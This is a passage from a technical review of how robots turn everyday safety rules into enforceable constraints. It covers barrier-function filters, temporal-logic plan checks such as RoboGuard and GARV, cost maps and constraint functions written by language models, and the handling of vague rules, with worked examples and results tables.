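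GPT-4o identifies constraints more accurately when asked about them one at a time. On a benchmark of more than 50 constraints, it found 78% of the correct ones when asked for the full list at once, but only 29% of its answers were right. With a separate question for every pair of object and relation, it found 99%, and 60% of its answers were right. Brunke and colleagues adjusted the prompt until it did well enough on their validation data, so the 99% may be too high. The remaining false constraints cause detours rather than spills. Setup is also slow, because 17 objects and 12 relations make 204 questions, and the system asks each one several times and takes the majority answer.

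Each unsafe relation becomes a region that the gripper must not enter. Its shape is a superquadric, a family of solids that ranges from ellipsoids to rounded boxes. With coordinates measured from its centre, the function

g(x, y, z) = (|x/a_x|^(2/ε₂) + |y/a_y|^(2/ε₂))^(ε₂/ε₁) + |z/a_z|^(2/ε₁)

is below 1 inside the solid, 1 on its surface and above 1 outside. The a's set the size, and smaller values of ε₁ and ε₂ make the corners squarer. The safety margin is h = g − 1.

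For "above", the system copies the laptop's points, moves the copies up beyond the robot's reach, and fits a solid to both sets, forming a column that rises from the laptop. A solid fitted to the laptop alone would only prevent collisions. An open laptop gets one solid for the keyboard and another for the screen.

Suppose the column over the 36-by-24-centimetre laptop is 120 centimetres tall, so that a_x = 18, a_y = 12 and a_z = 60, and both ε's are 0.5. Then

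h = (x/18)⁴ + (y/12)⁴ + ((height − 60)/60)⁴ − 1.

With the gripper 30 centimetres above the table, 9 along and 6 across, each fourth power is 0.06 and h is −0.81, which is a violation. At 27 along and 0 across, h is 4.1. The sign of h means the same as before, but its size is not a distance. Because the solid has rounded corners, h is positive (0.70) at 17 along and 11.5 across, even though the gripper is still over a corner of the laptop. The solid must be larger than the object, or squarer, to cover the corners.

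### Limiting the speed of approach

A filter that waited for h to reach zero would act too late, because an arm cannot stop instantly. Brunke and colleagues instead use a control barrier condition, which limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is zero at the boundary and grows with h. Far from the column the arm may approach quickly, and at the boundary it may not approach at all. If h starts positive and the condition always holds, h stays positive. For one comparison, Brunke and colleagues used α(h) = h² for normal motion and h²/4 for caution.

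The table shows both applied to the example, with time in seconds. The gripper moves straight towards the laptop along its length, 30 centimetres above the tabletop.

| Distance from the laptop's centre | h | Speed limit, normal | Speed limit, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 cm | 4.1 | 23 cm/s | 5.7 cm/s |
| 23 cm | 1.7 | 6.4 cm/s | 1.6 cm/s |
| 20 cm | 0.59 | 1.1 cm/s | 0.3 cm/s |
| 17.7 cm | 0 | 0 | 0 |

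The condition does not restrict movement away from the column. The filter runs 45 times per second, changing the commanded joint velocities as little as possible to satisfy this condition for every forbidden region and similar conditions for collisions and joint limits.

Rotation is an exception. Brunke and colleagues penalize tilting the cup rather than set a hard limit on it, because too many hard limits can leave the arm with no permitted motion. The median rotation speed was 75% lower with a cup of water than with a sponge, but the guarantee does not cover tilt. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026), on caregiving robots, also combines hard limits with soft constraints. Engineers fix the hard limits in advance, such as the minimum distance from a person, and barrier functions enforce them. Users' preferences are treated as soft constraints.

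The forbidden region also applies to a single point, the gripper's position. When the gripper is 20 centimetres from the laptop's centre, h is positive, but the rim of an 8-centimetre cup is already 2 centimetres over the laptop. An engineer can widen the column by the cup's radius, but that still doesn't limit where spilled water lands. Water that leaves the rim at 50 centimetres per second, 30 centimetres above the table, lands about 12 centimetres further on.

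### Tests on a real arm

In the main experiment, people steered a robot arm by remote control in three scenes, with five trajectories for each of eight combinations of scene and held object. For six of these combinations, the table gives the average share of time steps in which the arm broke at least one constraint.

| Scene and held object | No filter | Collision filter | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|
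| Books, dry sponge | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Books, cup of water | 70% | 65% | 0% |
| Laptop and books, cup of water | 59% | 42% | 0% |
| Laptop and books, lit candle | 65% | 51% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel, cup of water | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel, knife | 49% | 31% | 0% |

The middle column shows that collision avoidance helps little when the danger is in empty space. The zeros in the right column are weaker evidence than they appear, because Brunke and colleagues counted only violations of the constraints that the filter was enforcing, so a hazard that GPT-4o had overlooked would not have been counted. The experiment shows that the controller satisfies the constraints it is given, while the evidence that those constraints are complete comes from the benchmark.

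In a small user study on moving bottles, people completed 132 tasks per hour with the filter and 120 without it, and the share of time spent violating constraints fell from 5% to zero with the filter.

Brunke and colleagues also trained diffusion policies, which generate a movement by gradually removing noise from a random one, for five transport tasks in a real kitchen. In five trials of each task, the filter stopped the policies from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a pressurised spray can on a stove. The policies needed no retraining because the filter only changes their output. Gu, Cheng and Gao (2026), in *Graph-Fused Vision-Language-Action Models*, apply a similar filter to the output of a VLA that controls two arms.

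### Rules about the order of actions

A barrier condition of this kind looks only at where the arm is now, so it cannot express a rule about order, such as not touching the salad after the raw chicken. Linear temporal logic can. It adds operators for time to ordinary logic, including G for "always". The kitchen rule might read

G( touch(chicken) → (¬touch(salad) W wash(gripper)) ),

where ¬ means "not" and W means "until, or forever if that never happens". After touching the chicken, the robot must leave the salad alone until it has washed its gripper.

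*SafeManip* (2026) uses such formulas to judge manipulation in simulation. At each step it reads contacts, object motion and the gripper's state from the simulator and converts them into true-or-false predicates. It then checks the formulas over the whole run. Because the simulator's contacts are exact, camera errors don't affect these rules.

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, apply temporal logic to plans before a robot carries them out. Their system, RoboGuard, works with mobile robots whose planner is a language model. The scene graph has nodes for regions and objects. Edges between regions mark paths the robot can take, and an edge between an object and a region means the robot can reach the object from that region.

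A designer supplies general rules, such as avoiding hazardous areas. A second language model, which is not given the user's request, takes the rules and the current graph as input. It reasons step by step and writes a formula whose basic terms are actions on particular nodes. If the graph contains a construction area C, the formula may be G ¬goto(C). Software turns the formula into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that processes the plan one action at a time. If the automaton ends in an accepting state, the robot may run the plan. Otherwise, RoboGuard replaces the plan with one that follows from the safety formula.

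In simulation, Ravichandran and colleagues gave the planner requests designed to provoke harmful plans. The share of these requests that succeeded fell from 92.3% without RoboGuard to 2.3% with it, and every harmless task still went through. The logical check is exact, so the remaining failures came from formulas that were wrong or missing. Some scenes, for instance, required the language model to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. Step-by-step reasoning helped the model write the formulas. In tests in an office building, removing it raised the failure rate from 4.3% to 12.8%.

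### Events hidden inside an action

A plan can satisfy the formula for a rule while the robot breaks the rule. *GARV* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot told to go to a safe room, but the route there passes through construction area C. The plan contains a single action, such as goto(lab). It satisfies the formula G ¬goto(C) because it doesn't list entering C as an action.

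Before checking an action, GARV expands it using an action contract, which lists every sequence of events in the graph that the action might produce, including the regions along the way. It then searches all combinations of the robot's location, the state of the safety automaton and the current step of the plan. If no combination breaks the rule, GARV issues a certificate. Otherwise, it returns the route that breaks the rule, or the most efficient safe alternative when the navigation software can be made to follow a chosen route.

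That last condition matters when routes are equally short. In one test case, the planner selected a safe route, but another of the same length was unsafe. GARV did not certify the plan because the contract allowed the robot to take either.

Das and colleagues built 28 cases, 12 of which had a hazard hidden inside an action. GARV exposed all 12 and gave the expected answer on the rest. They designed the cases for this purpose, so the result confirms that the method works but does not show how common the problem is. They then ran 14 cases with RoboGuard and a language-model planner. Two unsafe plans passed RoboGuard's check but failed after GARV expanded them. RoboGuard caught two others by itself, five were safe, and five produced no verdict because the two programs required different formats for an inspection command.

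GARV also searched for detours in 90 tests on artificial maps with a hazard on the shortest route. It found a safe route in 72, and in the other 18 none existed within the permitted length. Deleting the forbidden region and recomputing the route gave the same answer in every test. GARV's more complex method is useful for rules that depend on history, such as one that allows the robot into an area only after it has visited a checkpoint.

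All these tests used fixed maps and no physical robot. The same problem is harder for an arm, because place(cup, shelf) leaves out the cup's entire path through the air. A graph of regions normally has no node for the space above a laptop. Someone would have to add one, or use a filter on the arm's motion to enforce that part of the rule.

### What a proof over the graph assumes

Each of these guarantees is a theorem, but a narrow one, and none of them shows that the graph matches the room. The barrier condition keeps a point out of a solid, RoboGuard's check ensures that a plan satisfies a formula, and GARV's certificate covers every route in its contract.

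The labels must be correct. If the errors in Gu and colleagues' graphs were independent, the chance of getting two labels and the relation between them all right would be 0.71 × 0.71 × 0.88, or about 44%. This estimate is crude, because some wrong labels are harmless and newer models do better, but the chance of an error grows with the number of objects a rule mentions.

The nodes must be complete. Rotondi and colleagues point out that current systems chain several perception modules together, so early mistakes lead to missing, duplicated or fragmented nodes. A duplicate laptop barely affects the liquids rule, because it only adds a second column in roughly the same place. But if the map contains only half of the laptop, the column covers only that half.

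The relations must also be up to date. Brunke and colleagues assume that nothing moves except what the robot carries, so if someone slides the laptop 20 centimetres along the table, the column stays where it was. RoboGuard writes new formulas as the graph changes. In one physical test, it added a rule as soon as the robot discovered a person, but it had no constraint to enforce until then. Rotondi and colleagues also note that most scene graphs store one best estimate of the world, with no record of how uncertain it is.

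*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) includes some of this uncertainty in its guarantee. Its system, CORE, works out rules from camera images as a mobile robot moves, marks safe and unsafe cells on a grid, and enforces the result with a barrier function. The barrier argument requires CORE to detect a hazard before the robot enters it. The theorem therefore starts from the probability of detecting an unsafe region at a given distance, and bounds the chance that the robot enters one without first detecting it. The bound depends on how many images the system can process before the robot arrives, so the robot must move slowly if the VLM is slow.

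Ravichandran and colleagues used detection rates measured on 100 images to guarantee that at least 90% of journeys would be safe. This allows up to 10% to be unsafe, but it is more informative than a guarantee of complete safety that assumes perfect vision. On a real four-legged robot, CORE succeeded in 26 of 30 trials. Three of the four failures came from hazards that it had missed or put in the wrong place.

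### Why a knife needs two nodes

The blade rule can fail even when every object has the right label. If the graph has a single node for the whole knife, a rule against touching that node also forbids touching the handle, as it would with a single bounding box. The graph needs separate nodes for the blade and the handle, each with its own points.

Vision models are poor at identifying the parts of an object. Kim and Kim (2026), in *OP3DSG*, found that models prompted for a part, such as "a chair leg", tend to return the whole object. *Rethinking Intermediate Representation for VLM-based Robot Manipulation* (2025) reports the same fault in Grounded SAM2, a widely used segmentation system. The 3D maps are also often coarse. Gu and colleagues thin their point clouds to one point per 2.5 centimetres, which leaves only one or two points across the width of a typical blade.

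OP3DSG therefore starts from a table of the parts that common objects have, so when it detects an oven, it searches for the door, handle and buttons. When it merges views, it compares colours as well as shapes and embeddings, because a part is usually made of a single material. *RoboSeg* similarly has a VLM choose the part names before segmentation.

In tests on indoor scenes, OP3DSG found 83.6% of the parts. ConceptGraphs found 16.7% with GPT-5 as its language model and 17.6% with GPT-4, so a better language model did not help. Without the table of parts, OP3DSG found 45.9%.

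In these scores, a part counts as found if the predicted box overlaps the true one at all and the label is close enough. When Kim and Kim required the shared volume to be at least 10% of the combined volume, OP3DSG found only 25.8% of parts, and the best competing system found 30.4%.

Even that test is far too lenient for a knife. If a knife has an 18-centimetre blade and a 12-centimetre handle, the system could predict a blade box of the right size but 14.7 centimetres too far towards the handle. The box would still overlap 3.3 centimetres of the blade, just enough to pass. But it would cover the entire handle and leave most of the blade outside, so a robot following a rule against touching "the blade" would avoid the handle and put its fingers on the real blade.

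Better training data may help. *InstructPart* (2025), a part-segmentation dataset, labels a knife's blade and handle separately and includes questions about which part is safe to hold. A robot would still have to locate the boundary between the blade and handle to within about a finger's width while its gripper blocks part of the view.

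## Cost functions and avoidance maps written by language models

A fixed list of relations covers a cup above a laptop, but it has no entry for the heat around a fireplace or the area a security camera can see. A language model can instead write a short program to define each rule. The program calls a vision system to find the objects, fills a grid with costs or defines a function of position, and passes the result to a planner, which searches for a path. The language model doesn't choose the robot's movements, and it needs to run only when the instruction changes.

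The best-known early system of this kind is *VoxPoser* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to direct a tabletop robot arm. One of its instructions was "open the top drawer and watch out for the vase".

### The maps in VoxPoser

An avoidance map is a grid over the workspace in which each cell holds the cost of moving there. VoxPoser's grid has 100 cells along each side, or a million in all. For the vase, GPT-4 can write a few lines of Python that create an empty map, call a "detect" function to locate the vase, and assign a high cost to every cell within, say, 10 centimetres of it. When the program calls "detect", one model draws a box around the vase, a second outlines it, a third tracks it from frame to frame, and depth cameras supply its 3D position.

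GPT-4 writes similar programs for the other maps. The affordance map has high values where the gripper should go, such as the drawer handle. The rotation map gives the gripper's orientation at each cell, the velocity map gives a multiplier for its speed, and another map sets whether the gripper is open or closed.

Only the affordance and avoidance maps affect the route. The system spreads the affordance values so that they fall with distance from the target, and blurs the avoidance values so that the cost fades out around the vase. It then scales both maps to a common range and combines them with weights of 2 and 1:

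cost = avoidance − 2 × affordance.

Huang and colleagues describe the cost as the negative of a weighted sum, but the two terms need opposite signs because high avoidance values are meant to repel the gripper. A greedy search builds the path by stepping towards cells with lower cost. VoxPoser then looks up the orientation, speed and gripper setting for each point, so a rule that appears only in the velocity map, such as moving slowly near the vase, cannot change the route. Five times per second, the arm carries out the first step and VoxPoser plans again by rerunning the stored program on new camera data.

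### A vase beside the path

In a small example, one horizontal layer of the map has three rows and five columns of 10-centimetre cells. The gripper starts at the left end of the middle row, the target is at the right end of that row, and the vase is in the middle of the top row. The attraction cost is 2 × (distance to the target) / (longest such distance in the grid), which ranks cells the same way as the affordance term. The avoidance cost is 1 at the vase, 0.60 one cell away, 0.36 one cell away diagonally, 0.13 two cells away, and 0.08 two cells along and one across.

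Without the vase, the gripper would stay in the middle row. The table shows the total cost of the cells it must choose between, for two avoidance weights. The top row has a higher total cost in every case.

| Column | Middle row, weight 1 | Bottom row, weight 1 | Middle row, weight 0.1 | Bottom row, weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.46 + 0.36 = 1.82 | 1.53 + 0.08 = 1.61 | 1.49 | 1.54 |
| 3 | 0.97 + 0.60 = 1.57 | 1.08 + 0.13 = 1.21 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
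| 4 | 0.49 + 0.36 = 0.85 | 0.69 + 0.08 = 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.69 |

With a weight of 1, the gripper moves down to the bottom row and passes 20 centimetres from the centre of the vase. With a weight of 0.1, it goes straight along the middle row and passes 10 centimetres from the centre. The user's sentence is the same in both cases and does not determine the weight.

The effective weight can also change by accident. If the scaling step divides each map by its largest value, adding a candle with a cost of 10 at the far end of the table would shrink the vase's cost from 1 to 0.1. The gripper would then return to the middle row, although nobody changed the rule about the vase.

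In tests on a real arm, VoxPoser moved to one object while avoiding another in nine out of ten trials, and in eight out of ten when experimenters pushed the arm or moved the objects. A comparison system, in which the language model called ready-made movements, failed every trial. Most of VoxPoser's errors on the real robot came from perception. Huang and colleagues found the detector less reliable on parts of objects, which makes the blade rule less reliable too. The planner also considers only the gripper's path, so the map does not keep the robot's elbow away from the vase.

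### Forbidden regions as Python functions

This kind of map penalizes some routes but does not rule any out. If a box blocked the bottom row of the grid, the planner would take the gripper past the vase at 10 centimetres, however large the penalty. A hard constraint of 15 centimetres would forbid the middle row, and the planner would find no path. The hard constraint is safer when the forbidden region is correct, but if a false detection puts a region in the way, it can make the task impossible, while a soft cost may only lead to a detour.

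Seffo, Djuhera and colleagues (2025) chose hard constraints in *Don't Do That!*, partly because a cost map cannot show that no acceptable path exists. In their system, STPR, a language model receives a description of the scene, the rule with any relevant numbers, and the first line of a Python function. The model completes the function, which takes a position (x, y, z) and returns True if the rule forbids that position.

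STPR turns this function into obstacles. The language model also specifies a box around the forbidden region. The system draws random points inside the box and keeps those for which the function returns True, normally 1,000 per rule. A standard search algorithm then rejects any position less than the robot's radius from a forbidden point. One of the two algorithms tested, A*, is complete, meaning that it always finds a path on its grid if one exists.

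The tests used a wheeled robot in a simulated house, with ten runs of each of four scenarios. Seffo and colleagues compared STPR with GPT-4o and o3-mini-high, both now old, which drew a path directly from an annotated floor plan.

| Rule | Correct result | STPR | GPT-4o | o3-mini-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out of a security camera's view | No path | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Avoid a hidden hole | Detour | 100% | 100% | 100% |
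| Stay out of the kitchen if an animal is there | No path | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Keep a safe distance from a fireplace | Detour | 100% | 0% | 10% |

STPR took 12 to 18 seconds per run, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model.

These perfect scores rest on less evidence than 40 runs would suggest. Seffo and colleagues noticed that a given language model either wrote a working function every time or never did, so ten runs of one scenario are close to a single test. The system also read object positions from the simulator's files, which removed perception errors.

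The failures came from variations on the main setup. The smallest language model, with one billion parameters, could not write a usable function for any scenario. A mid-sized one left out import statements until Seffo and colleagues adjusted the prompt. When they kept only 100 points per rule instead of 1,000, STPR planned invalid paths in the camera and fireplace scenarios. The functions were probably fine, but the points were too sparse to fill the forbidden regions. A*'s guarantee covers the sampled points but not the gaps between them.

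The prompt for the fireplace rule also leaves the formula open. It specifies a "hemispherical heat radiation model" with a heat intensity of 1,000, a dissipation factor of 0.5 and a safe threshold of 50. If heat falls off as 1000 × e^(−0.5d), where d is the distance in metres, it reaches the threshold at 6.0 metres. If the formula also divides by the area of a hemisphere, 2πd², heat reaches the threshold at 1.3 metres. Code for either formula would run without errors, and a planner would follow it exactly.

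Seffo and colleagues also tested a modified VoxPoser, which succeeded only in the hole scenario. In the kitchen scenario, it marked the animal's body as unsafe and then planned a path through the kitchen. In the fireplace scenario, it avoided the fireplace but not its heat. The fireplace result is not a fair test of the original VoxPoser, because the modified version left out the programs written by the language model. In the original, those programs can use a function that assigns a cost within any radius of an object, which the fireplace rule needs.

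*ReKep* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses hard constraints for robot arms. A vision model proposes numbered keypoints on the objects in an image, and GPT-4o writes Python functions of the keypoints' 3D positions. A constraint holds when its function is zero or less. For example, the function for carrying a teapot without spilling measures how far the pot tilts. A numerical solver updates the motion about ten times per second under these constraints, treating collision avoidance as a soft cost.

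For the blade rule, GPT-4o might write f = 3 − (distance in centimetres from gripper to blade keypoint). With one keypoint in the middle of an 18-centimetre blade, this forbids only the central 6 centimetres, a flaw that is easy to miss at a glance. A better function would measure the distance to a line between keypoints at the two ends of the blade.

### Costs for touching things

In a crowded cupboard, a rule against touching anything may leave no path to the object the robot needs. *IMPACT* (Ling, Owalekar and colleagues, 2025) uses a VLM, GPT-4o, to decide which objects tolerate contact, so the user doesn't have to name them. The model receives an image with numbered objects and gives each a whole-number score from 0 to 10, with higher scores for objects that tolerate contact less. In one scene it gave a toy bear 3 and a wine glass 8. The robot may push objects that score 5 or lower.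 The VLM supplies only these scores, and engineers wrote the code that uses them.

Pushing the bear is a bad idea if the glass stands behind it, so IMPACT makes the cost depend on direction. At each point on the edge of a pushable object, it samples possible outcomes of pushing inwards and scores each one from near 0 (dangerous) to 1 (safe), depending on what the object would hit. It averages these scores, giving more weight to the most direct pushes, to get f. The cost of pushing at that point is then

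M′ = αM + (1 − α)(10 − 10f),

where M is the object's original cost and α sets the balance between the two terms. Suppose α is 0.5. Pushing the bear into free space might give f = 0.9 and M′ = 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.0. Pushing it towards the glass might give f = 0.2 and M′ = 1.5 + 4.0 = 5.5.

A contact-aware version of A* uses these costs to choose among moving, rotating the gripper and pushing. A move costs 1 per unit of distance, a rotation costs 1.8, and a push costs 8 + 10M′. The two pushes in the example would therefore cost 28 and 63, so the robot would make even the safer one only to avoid a long detour. The search also tracks where each pushed object ends up, since a push that clears one route may block another.

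Ling and colleagues ran 3,200 simulated trials in 20 scenes. Their comparisons included LAPP, an earlier learned planner that takes as input a sentence describing what the robot may touch.

| Planner | Success rate |
|---|---|
| IMPACT | 73.75% |
| IMPACT with every object's cost set to 0 | 65.00% |
| A* with VLM costs but no directions | 57.50% |
| Best planner that tried to avoid all contact | 28.75% |
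| LAPP | 25.00% |

The VLM's knowledge of objects adds less than 9 percentage points to IMPACT's success rate. Taking direction into account matters more, and allowing contact at all probably matters most.

The definition of success is also lenient. The robot had to reach its target, keep the total VLM cost of the objects it touched below 10, keep contact under 100 seconds, and move each unsafe object less than 10 centimetres. A run in which it pushed the wine glass 9 centimetres could count as a success. A person chose which objects were unsafe, though, so the VLM's own judgments only partly determined success.

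In 200 trials with a real arm, IMPACT succeeded in 61%. LAPP succeeded in 49% with objects it had seen in training and 40% with new ones. IMPACT's failures included an arm that got stuck on a toy bear, a gripper that rotated too late and hit a bottle, and VLM costs that did not match people's preferences. The robot follows its planned path without sensing the scene again, so it cannot react if something moves.

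A planner can also combine permitted contact with hard constraints. In *Direct Contact-Tolerant Motion Planning With Vision Language Models*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) use a VLM to sort a mobile robot's laser scan points into movable and fixed obstacles. The robot may touch the movable ones but must keep a minimum distance from the fixed ones. In their tests, GPT-5 was always right when it labelled an obstacle as movable, while three other models were wrong about a quarter of the time. If the robot pushes something that doesn't move, the system relabels it as fixed and backs away. This corrects the mistake of labelling a heavy box as movable, but it doesn't protect a vase, which would move and break.

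### Constraints in trajectory optimisers

A trajectory optimiser computes a whole path at once by minimising a quantity such as fuel use, subject to constraints. In *Semantic Constraint Synthesis for Adaptive Trajectory Optimization via Large Language Models*, Brosius, Takubo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 add constraints to an existing optimiser for one spacecraft approaching another. One requirement was that the spacecraft stay within 30 metres of its target for at least 15,000 seconds in the middle of the trajectory.

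They tested three such requirements, with 100 trials each, and counted a trial as a success if the code ran and the trajectory behaved as required. When GPT-5.2 received the existing code and a mathematical description of the problem, 95% to 98% of trials succeeded. With the code alone, 0% to 5% did. Having another model first write the constraint as mathematics did not help, as 91% to 96% of trials succeeded, but the requirements may have been too simple to need this step. When GPT-5.2 received that mathematics without the description of the problem, success on one requirement dropped to 51%.

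The example code that Brosius and colleagues print for their third requirement has mistakes. The spacecraft must stay behind its target for the first 75% of the trajectory. The code loops over the time steps with a counter k, but every pass applies the constraint at the midpoint, so the spacecraft could overtake the target before or after that moment. The requirement also limits the total velocity change in the first half to 2 millimetres per second, whereas the code applies that limit to each of about 100 steps. An optimiser would accept this code without reporting an error, although the printed example may be a simplified version of what ran.

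A language model makes fewer mistakes when it has less to write. In *From Language to Task Maps*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol 60 instructions for a robot arm under two conditions. In the first, the model only chose objects and relations from a registered list, and engineers' code supplied the geometry. In the second, it also had to specify which directions each relation constrains and which it leaves free. It made critical errors in 19 cases in the first condition and 58 in the second. It chose the objects and relations correctly in 41 cases in each condition, so specifying the geometry caused most of the difference. Because this extra step gave the model more chances to be wrong, the result supports using registered relations wherever one fits.

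Thirteen of the 58 errors involved specifying geometry that the instruction did not call for, which can look like extra caution. For example, an arm can keep a cup upright while turning it about its vertical axis, but a constraint that fixes the cup's full orientation prevents this. When Park and colleagues fixed one such free direction in three simulated tasks, the arm stalled every time, and its median distance from completing the task grew by 20 to 71 millimetres.

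### Which errors get caught

Generated constraints can fail in three broad ways. The code may not run, it may run but express the wrong rule, or it may be correct but receive wrong information from the vision system. The table shows which checks can catch common failures.

| Error | Interpreter or solver | Unit test | Human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing import | Yes | Yes | Often |
| Wrong sign, so the vase attracts the gripper | No | Yes, by comparing a point near the vase with one far away | Often |
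| Wrong unit, such as metres for centimetres | Only if it leaves no path | Yes, with a known distance | Often |
| Wrong region, such as a heat zone of 1.3 metres instead of 6 | Only if it leaves no path | Only if the tester knows the right answer | Only with knowledge of the subject |
| Constraint applied at one moment instead of many | No | Yes, by checking several moments | If careful |
| Laptop labelled as a book | No | No, if the test supplies the labels | Not from the code |

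A solver can reveal an error that makes the problem impossible to solve, though it can't distinguish such an error from a correct rule that leaves no path. It gives no warning when an error makes the problem easier. For example, if a 10-centimetre buffer is mistakenly written as 10 metres, the robot won't move and someone will investigate, but if it is written as 10 millimetres, the planner finds a shorter path and reports success.

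Code that fails to run is the easiest to fix. *HELIOS* (2026), a system that writes trajectory-optimisation code, raised the share of its programs that compiled from 36–55% to 64–100% by sending compiler errors back to the language model. The repairs fixed faults such as duplicate definitions and left the mathematics unchanged. Hong, Wei and Zhang's *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (2026) prevents some of these faults by accepting only commands in a fixed format, and then checks each motion for collisions. A well-formed command with the wrong buffer distance would still get through.

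Language models often make errors of meaning in code even when they have already written the rule as mathematics. *ORSMT* (2026) compared the mathematics and code that language models wrote together for optimisation problems outside robotics. In the 951 pairs for which the comparison was complete, the code omitted a restriction, the dangerous error for a safety rule, in 415 and added one in 546. Some pairs had both errors.

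Behavioural tests can catch some of these errors. *OptiLoop* (2026), also outside robotics, changes a price and checks whether the generated program responds in the right direction, which exposes sign errors in code that runs normally. The equivalent for an avoidance map is to move the vase and check that the high-cost cells move with it. The tester doesn't need to know the correct cost, only the direction in which it should change.

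Formal verification is stronger, but it needs a correct statement of the rule to check against. In *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies* (2025), a logic solver checks a robot's program against a specification that a language model also wrote. If that model misinterpreted the instruction, the program can pass and still be wrong. Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) acknowledge a similar weakness in *VASO*, where a model checker tests plans for ground robots and drones against rules in temporal logic. A language model writes the functions that convert speeds and positions into true-or-false statements, and an error there can invalidate the guarantee. For example, if such a function ignored vertical speed, a drone moving at 0.9 metres per second forwards and 0.9 downwards would pass a limit of 1 metre per second, although its actual speed is about 1.27.

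As with scene graphs, none of these checks helps if the vision system puts the vase in the wrong place. To catch this, someone has to compare the map with the room, for example by drawing the forbidden region over the live camera image before the arm moves.

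## Vague wording and rules that depend on context

Everyday safety rules rarely include the numbers a generated program needs, and they leave out other information too. Four kinds of gap are common.

A vague rule may lack a threshold. "Don't put the cup near the laptop" makes clear that distance matters, but not how much distance is enough. A rule may also leave unclear which quantity to limit. "Be careful with the knife" could limit the robot's speed, its grip force or its distance from people, so someone has to decide what to measure before choosing a value.

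A rule such as "don't touch that one" can leave it unclear which object is meant. Pointing helps, but it doesn't always remove the ambiguity. In *That and There* (2019), people watched a robot arm point at a table with two cups. When the cups' distances from the indicated spot differed by less than about 10 centimetres, people tended to call the gesture ambiguous.

Finally, a clear rule may apply only in some situations. Carrying a cup over a laptop is dangerous only if the cup is full, but the command "move the cup" is the same either way. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (2026) found this problem with plain-language commands to industrial machines. Seven commands from its list of harmless ones also appeared in a separate test that specified the machine's state, and five of them were unsafe in at least one state.

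### "Be quiet around the bed"

Feng and colleagues use a language model to fill in thresholds and quantities that a rule leaves out. Their system for wheeled robots sorts rules into three classes. Spatial exclusion constraints keep the robot out of a region ("avoid the swimming pool"). Kinematic modulation constraints limit its speed ("slow down on the carpet"). Abstract intent constraints are vague ("be extra careful near stairs"), and the model has to turn them into distances, speeds or both.

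For every class, GPT-4o fills in the same short form, with fields for distance, speed and turning speed. Its prompt describes the robot, gives a few worked examples, and tells the model to ask the user about ambiguous or conflicting instructions.

None of the fields is for sound, so when the instruction is "be quiet around the bed", the model has to infer that a slower robot is usually quieter. It might then enter a buffer of 1 metre, a speed limit of 0.3 metres per second and a turning limit of 0.5 radians per second. A robot could satisfy all three and still be noisy, for example by beeping constantly.

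The vision system next looks for the bed. One segmentation model can search for almost any word but draws rough outlines, while another draws accurate outlines without matching them to the word. The system keeps the accurate outlines that overlap the rough one enough, uses depth readings to place the bed in 3D, and flattens it onto a floor map. The map gives d, the distance from the robot to the edge of the bed, with d negative when the robot is inside the outline.

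With v for the robot's speed and ω for its turning speed, each class has its own formula:

- exclusion: l = d
- speed: l = min(v_max − v, ω_max − ω)
- intent: l = max(d, min(v_max − v, ω_max − ω))

The safety margin is l minus the buffer. If several rules are active, the smallest margin counts.

As printed, the speed formula contains no distance term, so "slow down on the carpet" would slow the robot everywhere. The intent formula includes distance and takes a maximum, so the robot can satisfy it by being either far enough away or slow enough. That suits the bed rule, since a delivery robot may have to go right up to the patient.

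However, the printed version subtracts the buffer from the whole maximum, so it subtracts metres from metres per second. For a robot driving straight, the table compares this version with one that subtracts the buffer only from the distance.

| Distance from the bed and speed | Margin as printed | Margin with the buffer subtracted from d only |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m, 0.8 m/s | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 m, 0.8 m/s | −0.4 | −0.4 |
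| 0.6 m, 0.2 m/s | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 m, stationary | −0.4 | 0.3 |

As printed, the formula counts even a stationary robot 60 centimetres from the bed as breaking the rule. The speed term never exceeds 0.3, so it can't offset the 1-metre buffer, and "be quiet around the bed" becomes "stay a metre away from the bed". The second version of the formula expresses the intended rule, and the actual code may well use it.

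Even the second version is too permissive for some warnings. It sets no minimum distance for a slow robot, so under "be extra careful near stairs" the robot could creep up to the top step. Another of Feng and colleagues' test instructions is "Fruits can fall from the trees", and a robot that drives slowly under a tree spends longer in danger. The language model can avoid this by choosing an exclusion zone instead, but the form doesn't require it to.

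### The filter and its results

The filter samples 50 possible motion sequences, scores each by its lowest margin, and then samples again around the best one. The best score approximates the worst-case value V.

Feng and colleagues built two versions. The first switches to the safest sequence found when the planned action scores 0.25 or less. They chose 0.25 because the robot's radius is 0.25 metres, but for a speed rule the same threshold means staying 0.25 metres per second below the limit. The second version tries 25 alternative actions and picks the one closest to the plan that doesn't use up the margin too quickly. It takes 10 milliseconds, compared with 2 for the first, and changes speed more smoothly.

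The tests used simulated homes, gardens and public spaces, with five runs per instruction and noise-free sensors. The last column shows results for a comparison filter that only avoids collisions.

| Type of rule | Runs | Kept the rule | Kept it and reached the goal | Kept it with collision avoidance only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion zone | 20 | 100% | 90% | 25% |
| Not beneath an object | 25 | 100% | 92% | 80% |
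| Buffer distance | 10 | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Speed | 30 | 93% | 90% | 17% |
| Several rules at once | 15 | 93% | 73% | 33% |
| Vague intent | 10 | 100% | 60% | 0% |

Vague rules had the lowest success rate, and every failure was a timeout. In two runs the vision system marked too large an area as forbidden, and in two the filter kept overriding the planner. The 100% in that row is weak evidence, because "be extra careful" gives no number to check against. It shows only that the robot followed one interpretation of the rule, which may not be the user's.

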